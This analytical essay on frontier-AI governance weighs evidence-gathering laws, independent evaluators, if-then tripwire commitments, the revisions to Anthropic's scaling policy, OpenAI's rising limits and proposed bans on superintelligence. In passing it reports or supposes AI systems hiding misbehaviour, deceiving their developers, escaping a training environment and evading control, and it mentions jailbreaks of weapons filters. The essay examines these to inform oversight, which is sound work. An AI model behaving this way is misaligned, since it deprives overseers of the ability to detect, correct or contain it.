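The number of reports is also hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, points out that reports could fall because models have become better at hiding their misbehaviour. It also argues that reporting is especially valuable now, while misaligned models still cheat openly and hide it badly. If so, a reporting duty that starts in 2026 would yield more information than one that starts a few years later, and waiting has a downside even if it leads to a better definition.

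### Outside evaluation

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. That is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, but the developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so most small companies would escape. The framework covers four areas of risk:

- biological weapons;
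- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse.

Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and system cards, much as California and New York already require, and a risk report at least every six months. The report would set out what the company's models can do in each area, which threats the company is tracking and how much risk remains after its safeguards. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who knows everything the company knows. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, including by hostile states and their own staff, and test those defences regularly.

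Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would be free to publish criticism as long as it kept trade secrets and security matters confidential.

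Anthropic admits that a mature industry of such evaluators does not exist yet. It also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. It would also like governments to develop the ability to do the evaluations themselves.

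The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI blueprint for reading like a list of obligations when it is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. Anthropic does state its prerequisites, but its timetable is optimistic. An evaluator needs staff who understand frontier models, an agreed standard for evaluations and funding from outside the company it is judging. Six months is enough to sign a contract with one of the few existing organisations, but probably not to build a profession. Governments that want outside evaluation by 2028 would therefore need to start paying for it well before they make it compulsory.

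### The power to block a model

Amodei bases the last step on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Developers would have to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

The framework is more tentative than the essay and offers lawmakers several options. Under one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed or published the required reports, or if the outside evaluator lacked the necessary qualifications, independence, time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models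 already in use.

Anthropic worries about officials abusing this power and suggests several ways to limit it. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent dangers. It might have to treat equally capable models alike. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so officials who spotted a danger could do nothing if the developer and a qualified evaluator had both missed it. An aviation regulator under the same rule could not ground an aircraft on the advice of its own engineers. This would be less of a problem if the agency also served as the evaluator, which Anthropic says would be ideal but which governments cannot do yet.

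Under these proposals, lawmakers would set detailed, binding rules for developers on deadlines, documents and penalties, but would not specify which test a model must pass or how much risk counts as "significant". This is roughly what one would expect from people who know how to collect information but are less sure what it will show.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds partly address that criticism, because the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a newcomer would face the full set of duties around the time it became a serious competitor.

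### Why Amodei stopped there in June

Amodei accepts that these powers may soon be too weak. The most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and threaten all of humanity. Severe biological risks, for example, could be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders. But he declines to propose rules for such systems. The measures he wants now would have been hard to design in 2024, and he expects the same difficulty with the next set: "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He thinks governments should regulate the dangers that are emerging and lay the foundations for responding faster to new ones.

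Gathering evidence first works if the next danger comes with as much warning as Mythos did. Anthropic noticed what the model could do before any disaster occurred and had some time to respond. A system that could escape its developer's control might not leave as much time. Amodei himself worries that policymakers' first moves are at least a year behind the technology.

The groundwork for rules is also weakest for the risks that would matter most with a superintelligence. Anthropic's framework lists many ways to prepare for biological and cyber attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and helping small hospitals and water companies to patch their software. It argues that governments should start now because such defences take years to build. For loss of control and automated research, it offers little beyond developing ways to detect and contain or shut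 down AI systems that are acting outside their developers' control, and it says this work is less mature.

### Models used only inside a company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported much of the framework in June but objected that it entirely ignored how companies develop and use frontier models internally. He considers this one of the main ways things could go wrong. If a developer can freely build superintelligent agents and use them internally, a power to block public release may come too late.

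Mowshowitz's objection mostly holds for superintelligence, though "entirely" is too strong. The framework's risk reports would have to cover any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones on sale, and a model that deceived its own developer could trigger an incident report. But a company can train and start using a new model in the six months between risk reports. The remedies also apply only to deployment. An agency might argue that this includes deployment to a company's own staff, but none of them would let it stop a training run.

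California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Officials would learn of a risk from these summaries but would not gain the power to act on it.

In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes placing outsiders permanently inside the laboratories, where they could read the logs, follow the internal chat and question executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. In September Amodei made a similar commitment for Anthropic, under which independent evaluators would get ongoing access much like an employee's and would check the training process as well as finished models. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside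 a bank's staff.

### From evidence to speed limits

By November Amodei also wanted the law to cover work inside AI labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines federal legislation with five elements. Three of them, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, build on what Anthropic had already proposed. The other two are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a duty to pace the frontier of AI. Both would restrict development before anyone had seen a fully self-improving system, so within six months Amodei had come to support some of the early restraint he had thought premature in June.

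*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two steps of its own. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make future models more capable.

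Unlike the June framework, the wait at least allows some time for checking between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. Two weeks may not be long enough to find anything, though. Amodei acknowledged that it was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Amodei also wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also backed Amodei's view that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Such a bill would have to pass a Congress that has so far done little. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats, whose leaders have called for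 legislation, will control both chambers from January, though the White House may resist.

Amodei defends the timing of this change by asking what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

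Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a year or two of slowdown would be enough. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If that is right, American evidence-gathering could go to plan and still not finish in time.

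### How much evidence lawmakers should need

People on all sides of this debate say that policy should follow the evidence. During the fight over SB 1047, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from the kind of advanced models the bill addressed. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, replied that this was broadly true but that nobody should want such evidence, because the clearest proof of a catastrophic risk comes when the catastrophe happens.

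A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a technology is safe. If a technology had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of getting through five years without one. A harmless technology would certainly get through them too, so that record would barely help anyone tell the two apart.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare the demand for more evidence to earlier campaigns in which the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made the same demand to delay regulation. They add that if lawmakers reject a transparency law for lack of evidence of harm, they lose information that could have provided that evidence. They therefore propose that regulation should first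 aim to find out about risks.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, is much closer to this position than the dispute suggests. It too calls for policy that generates evidence as well as following it, and it recommends more testing before release, more disclosure about safety practices, monitoring of harms afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan is a co-author, despite his doubts about superintelligence as a basis for policy. Both papers therefore give lawmakers little reason to delay disclosure rules.

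They leave more room for disagreement about binding restrictions, and much of that disagreement is about what counts as evidence. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. By that standard, a law against a harm that has never happened can be evidence-based. Lofgren's letter implies a stricter test, under which only observed harm counts.

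Casper and his colleagues are right that demanding observed harm favours delay when the harm would be catastrophic. But a government that accepted any plausible model of disaster as sufficient could justify almost any restriction. A sensible compromise is to ask for more evidence as the measure becomes more burdensome. An incident report takes a developer little effort, so reasonable suspicion should be enough to require one, whereas blocking a model for a year should require much stronger evidence. The four steps follow this pattern fairly closely. The compromise is hard to apply when only a burdensome measure would help and strong evidence for it would arrive too late.

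In 2024, Bommasani and co-authors proposed "a forward-looking design, or blueprint, for AI policy" that would match possible developments, such as a new capability or a proven harm, to candidate responses. Transformer welcomed the idea but argued that it was too soon to write particular responses into law, because nobody yet knew enough about which capabilities to look for. It still called for a legal framework to be in place beforehand, because if lawmakers began only after a model had become dangerous and then took another 24 months to pass a law, they might be too late.

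## The case for agreeing on triggers in advance

Supporters of if-then commitments want to debate how to respond to a dangerous model before one exists. A developer or government promises to hold back any model that gains a specified capability until specified safeguards are in place. They decide the condition and the response in advance, but the date depends on when a model gains the capability.

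People can agree on an if-then commitment without agreeing on how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks the danger is decades away, or imaginary, can expect to pay for little more than some tests. Painter (2025) makes this point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, and also draws on experience advising AI companies as METR's policy director. Executives can treat safety and security as optional extras when there is no such commitment, Painter writes, but they hire people to build a missing safeguard once its absence could delay the next model.

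### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. (Karnofsky has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president.) The primer's main example is a model that gives expert advice on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace the expert would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model.

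A commitment starts with a "tripwire capability", the ability that triggers the safeguards. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000, six months and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%.

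Developers then need a test. Ideally, they would give a model to a group of such people, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers look for substitutes. They can set volunteers equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model over chat to see where novices get stuck. The cheapest test, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If testers tried hard to get the best out of a model and it still does badly, it is probably nowhere near the tripwire, but doing well doesn't show that it is close.

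The safeguards must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice. They must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements has a duty not to deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

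Karnofsky did not want governments to impose particular commitments yet. In the primer's example timetable, companies would experiment for a year or two, and formal standards and outside audits would follow. Lawmakers might have proven practices to build on after about two years, in late 2026. Karnofsky also warned against assuming that the commitments would be good enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if those arrived within a few years.

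### Tripwires for systems that surpass people

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- making professional persuasion much more effective for the money spent;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources;
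- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it.

To qualify, a capability had to carry a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, since easy precautions don't require an elaborate commitment. Fraud is a serious harm but might not qualify, because banks would probably use AI themselves to respond to the early cases before losses grew that large.

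Most of these tripwires describe things that some people can already do. Karnofsky chose them partly for that reason, to avoid speculating about models that can affect the world in arbitrary ways. This makes them easier to test, but none of them describes a superintelligence. The closest is automated AI research. Painter explains that once AI systems can improve themselves, a company can no longer say with confidence what its models cannot do, so it cannot rule out the other dangers either. A commitment meant to prepare for superintelligence would therefore have to take effect by the time AI research is automated, while people can still say roughly what the systems can do.

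Tests become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run within about a year, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, its developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, because no practical test could show otherwise. By February 2025, Painter thought it was getting harder to prove that a model was incapable of something. On METR's AI research tasks, which take a skilled person eight hours, models were doing about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that companies might have to base some triggers on incident reports or on how people use the models.

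### How three companies treated the highest levels

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind by the time Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment came out. None of them knew what would make the most capable models safe, and their 2024 versions handled this uncertainty differently.

OpenAI rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four categories of risk. It would deploy a model only if the rating was "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop it further only if the rating was "high" or below. OpenAI could therefore commit to stopping at "critical" without knowing in advance which safeguards would work. But somebody at the company still had to judge whether safeguards had lowered the rating, so an optimistic assessment could let development continue.

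Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and listed possible security and deployment measures, but did not specify which measures went with which level. It would decide case by case, and said it intended to match measures to levels in a later version. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause work "or implement additional protocols", which could include more precise tests.

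Anthropic went furthest in tying safeguards to capabilities, but only for the capability levels it expected to reach first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it described levels 2 and 3 in significant detail and left level 4 and above "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. Anthropic thus made an early promise to pause but deferred most of the detail about the higher levels that the promise covered.

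### What happened to Anthropic's policy

The first real test of such triggers came in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards for a new model. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping a novice make a weapon was low, though it had not shown that the model could do so. In February 2026 it still couldn't say whether the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but this proved little, and a large laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

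Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to work on this, and Karnofsky doubts it would have happened without something very like the policy. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies have since built similar filters to block help with biological weapons.

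The policy also had an escape clause, which became broader over time, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) documents. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

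Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, compare it with the earlier policy:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards are not ready | No such commitment |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current models, the higher ones never clearly defined | Safeguards for the next level only |
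| Protecting weights from theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated research | A model that can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Explain in an "affirmative case" how risks have become acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals on a public roadmap; the industry *should* make a "strong argument" for safety |

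Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for later ones. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions since then, the latest from July.

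### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic gives three reasons that reinforce each other. It could not tell clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And it could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the upper levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

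Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring a threshold crossed would have been extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would have brought little public benefit. Karnofsky doesn't think that anyone made an unreasonable call, but a company's promise to itself is still seriously flawed when the people who decide whether its condition has been met are the ones who would be harmed if it has.

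Detailed requirements also diverted effort. Amodei remarked that requirements of little value could take up 95% of compliance work, and Karnofsky describes a concrete case of this problem. To meet the level 3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a large file of weights. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required stopping a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights.

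In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. One goal, set in February, was to find jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic met it in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some support for Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards goals they can reach. But Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of meeting it from the start, and judged the result itself.

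Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

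### The critics and Karnofsky's replies

Critics say that this is how such promises always end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those that Anthropic abandoned. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime opponent of building superintelligence, who claimed to have called the policy empty all along. (One reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.)

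The policy produced safeguards that Anthropic would probably not have built otherwise, so "empty" is too strong. The criticism fits the policy's upper levels much better. Once a model could do a junior researcher's job, the old policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing why the risk was acceptable. Anthropic dropped that requirement while it was expecting much stronger models soon.

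Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. The goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these needs an unbreakable promise. Not every early supporter saw it quite that way. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that even preliminary policies reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely, but that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. The 2024 primer's definition includes a duty to delay with no exceptions, though the primer recommends escape clauses much later, in a section on limitations.

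Some critics asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old policy and publicly invoked its escape clause when the time came, which would at least have warned people. Karnofsky expects that nobody would have been alarmed, because the evidence was still ambiguous, and that other companies would have learned only that such commitments can be dropped when they become inconvenient.

Another criticism is that few lawmakers have turned company thresholds into law, though supporters hoped they would. Karnofsky concedes that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Lawmakers have been more willing to use compute thresholds. Legislators in California and New York have in effect required companies to have a framework but left the trigger voluntary.

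Some critics conclude that people who cared about AI risk misdirected their effort when they spent years helping companies write policies and designing tests to go with them. They could instead have pressed for measures that slow AI development directly, such as legal liability, licensing or a moratorium on new data centres, or explained the danger to politicians. On this view, a policymaker who takes the danger seriously usually comes to want to prevent superintelligence, and will find many ways to act without waiting for a test result.

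Karnofsky answers that attempts to slow AI down have fared even worse. Testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has changed how companies behave, and has shaped California's SB 53 and the European code of practice for the most capable models. Politicians are much more willing to require things that companies already do. Karnofsky thinks a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no risk and deprived researchers of years of useful work on more capable models. He thinks a pause at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy would have come when there was more to gain.

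Most of this argument is persuasive against people who wanted an immediate pause, but it is less persuasive against those who wanted liability or licensing rules, which can start modestly and be tightened later. Supporters of such rules have also had little success, though, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after legislators had softened it. Nobody knows whether the outcome would have been different if the people writing company policies had joined the effort to pass it.

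### Whether people keep lines drawn earlier

Some people who favour a pause have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which AI companies would act as if they had made commitments several years ago and honour them now. In 2020, a company might have promised to pause development if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least look like this. Nobody has agreed on the right safeguards, so proponents argue that companies should stop until safety researchers agree on some and companies put them in place.

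The exercise helps counter the tendency to accept each new capability because it is only slightly more alarming than the last. But it lets someone who already knows what AI has done decide what people in 2020 would have promised. Those people might also have drawn the line badly. Deception in a laboratory test is more worrying in a model that could do great damage than in one that can barely finish a task. Supporters reply that looking dangerous should be enough to justify a pause, and that waiting for certainty defeats the purpose.

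The triggers that companies wrote down are a fairer test. With biological weapons, Anthropic did roughly what it had promised. It could not rule out the danger, so it turned on the safeguards, and it describes the burden as reasonable. But it rewrote the promises that would have required it to protect weights against states or stop work, before it reached the triggers for them. One company's record is limited evidence, but it suggests that developers keep the commitments that are easy to meet and revise the demanding ones, and a commitment about superintelligence would be among the most demanding.

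A company can reasonably revise a line when it has learned something since drawing it. Anthropic seems to have learned that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the problem with competitors was already known. METR's first post on these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, discussed cautious developers slowing down while others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also thought from the start that security against states was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon, and assumed that people would "figure something out" if it did.

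### OpenAI's proposal of rising limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI asked every leading developer to accept shared limits, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. Its post proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would have developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow.

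This resembles an if-then commitment, but the condition is general intelligence instead of a particular danger such as weapons advice. That could help with risks nobody has thought of, which a list of specific dangers would miss. It also makes any particular limit harder to justify, because nobody knows how much smarter than people a system can be before people lose control of it. Constantin reports that OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

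The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It sets no timetable for settling these questions. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Anthropic struggled because its tests could show neither that a model was dangerous nor that it was safe. Under OpenAI's second principle, a developer in that position would have to stop unless it could demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient. If all the leading companies followed that rule, none would have to prove a danger before asking its competitors to wait. But if each company judged its own demonstration, it would face the same pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, this time to declare its safeguards good enough.

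Altman and Brockman had left similar gaps in their 2023 post with Sutskever. OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design that process. The new post again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

OpenAI says it halted work on its strongest models in September because an agent escaped from its closed training environment, Constantin reports. Together with the delay that Anthropic announced in November, this counts somewhat against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own. But Karnofsky was talking about pauses that a policy written in advance would force on a company. OpenAI was responding to an incident, and Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Both companies could also decide for themselves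 when to start again.

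## The case for prohibiting superintelligence before it exists

A prohibition would stop work on superintelligence until people have good reason to think it safe, whereas if-then commitments let development continue until a test or an incident gives someone a reason to stop. Supporters of a prohibition would not let the companies decide when to resume work.

People usually make technology safe by learning from failures. After a plane crash, for example, engineers find the fault and fix it in the next aeroplane. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can count on this method for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect the hardest problems of alignment, or getting AI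 systems to pursue the aims people intend, to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it, so governments have to decide whether anyone may build such a system before one exists.

This argument does not depend on catastrophe being certain. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such percentages are guesses. That is fair, but the case rests less on the percentage than on which mistake would be easier to reverse. A mistaken ban would delay the benefits by years, and some people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, but a later government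 could lift the ban. A mistaken decision to build superintelligence may be impossible to reverse. This argument fails if the risk is negligible, and it is weaker if the ban could never end.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient. Scher and colleagues reply that AI is likely to produce at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that is much cheaper to attack with than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might strike before the defenses are ready.

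### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to block some kinds of AI and allow others. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) distinguishes them by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in one or two of these can be a very useful tool, but one that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three could replace people wholesale. Aguirre thinks competition and the system's ability to improve itself would then lead quickly to superintelligence.

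Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times faster than the executive does. The executive could not keep up, and a superintelligence would also do things that the person in charge could not understand. Aguirre compares that person to a fern trying to run General Motors, and writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". In a footnote he admits that the formal results are less thorough than that suggests, and hopes that very different methods might produce a provably safe system. The comparison does not show that things would go badly. Aguirre accepts that a superintelligence might treat people kindly, but objects that people would no longer have any say in how they were treated.

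Aguirre separates what governments must prohibit, mainly runaway progress to superintelligence, from what they must manage, such as today's powerful general models. He wants definitions of prohibited work to be "as crisp as possible". He would rely on strong institutions to govern managed systems, because these involve too many grey areas for crisp definitions.

A prohibition of this kind is early and strict, but the conditions for lifting it can stay general. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely, and he does not try to list what that understanding will consist of. Legislators can similarly ban the sale of unapproved medicines without predicting which future drugs will work. A legislator can therefore accept most of what Ball and Amodei say about ignorance and still vote for a ban, because writing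 good safety rules for a superintelligence requires knowing how to make one safe, and a ban doesn't require such rules.

A prohibition has to apply before training. Aguirre argues that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They would set limits well below the point of danger because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. This avoids the trouble Anthropic had with its triggers, since regulators would not have to wait for a test to show that a model was dangerous.

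### Three texts

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is the shortest and best known of the proposals. Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. Bloomberg also lists Prince Harry and Steve Bannon as signatories. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the Statement asks for a ban, whereas a 2023 appeal asked for a temporary pause.

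Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and published its text on September 23. Scher and colleagues drafted a model treaty, with articles and commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

| | What it would prohibit | Who decides when it ends | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
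| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Building or deploying AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Congress | Only by a change in the law |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Draft agreement | Developing superintelligence, training above 10^24 operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | The United States and China, each with a veto | No fixed test; the authors suggest several conditions |

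The Statement leaves the most open, because it does not identify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a consensus is "broad" if a fifth of them dissent. Public buy-in is easier to measure. A comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. These figures show support for a ban, but public opinion could also keep a ban in place after scientists were satisfied. It could also turn against a ban before scientists were satisfied, and the Statement guards against ending the ban in that case by requiring both conditions.

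### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence but only pause the advanced AI that comes before it. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was ready (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

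The pause applies from 10^25 operations of computation, the same threshold at which Anthropic's June framework would have required disclosure from the largest developers. The bill sets strict rules for who must stop, but leaves almost all the rules for resuming to an agency that does not exist yet.

Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and never do business again. Heavy penalties make sense for a harm that nobody could compensate, because they punish people for breaking the ban before any harm has happened, whereas a lawsuit would come only after a catastrophe. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the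 ban, though it is unclear how officials would destroy a system that surpassed them at most tasks.

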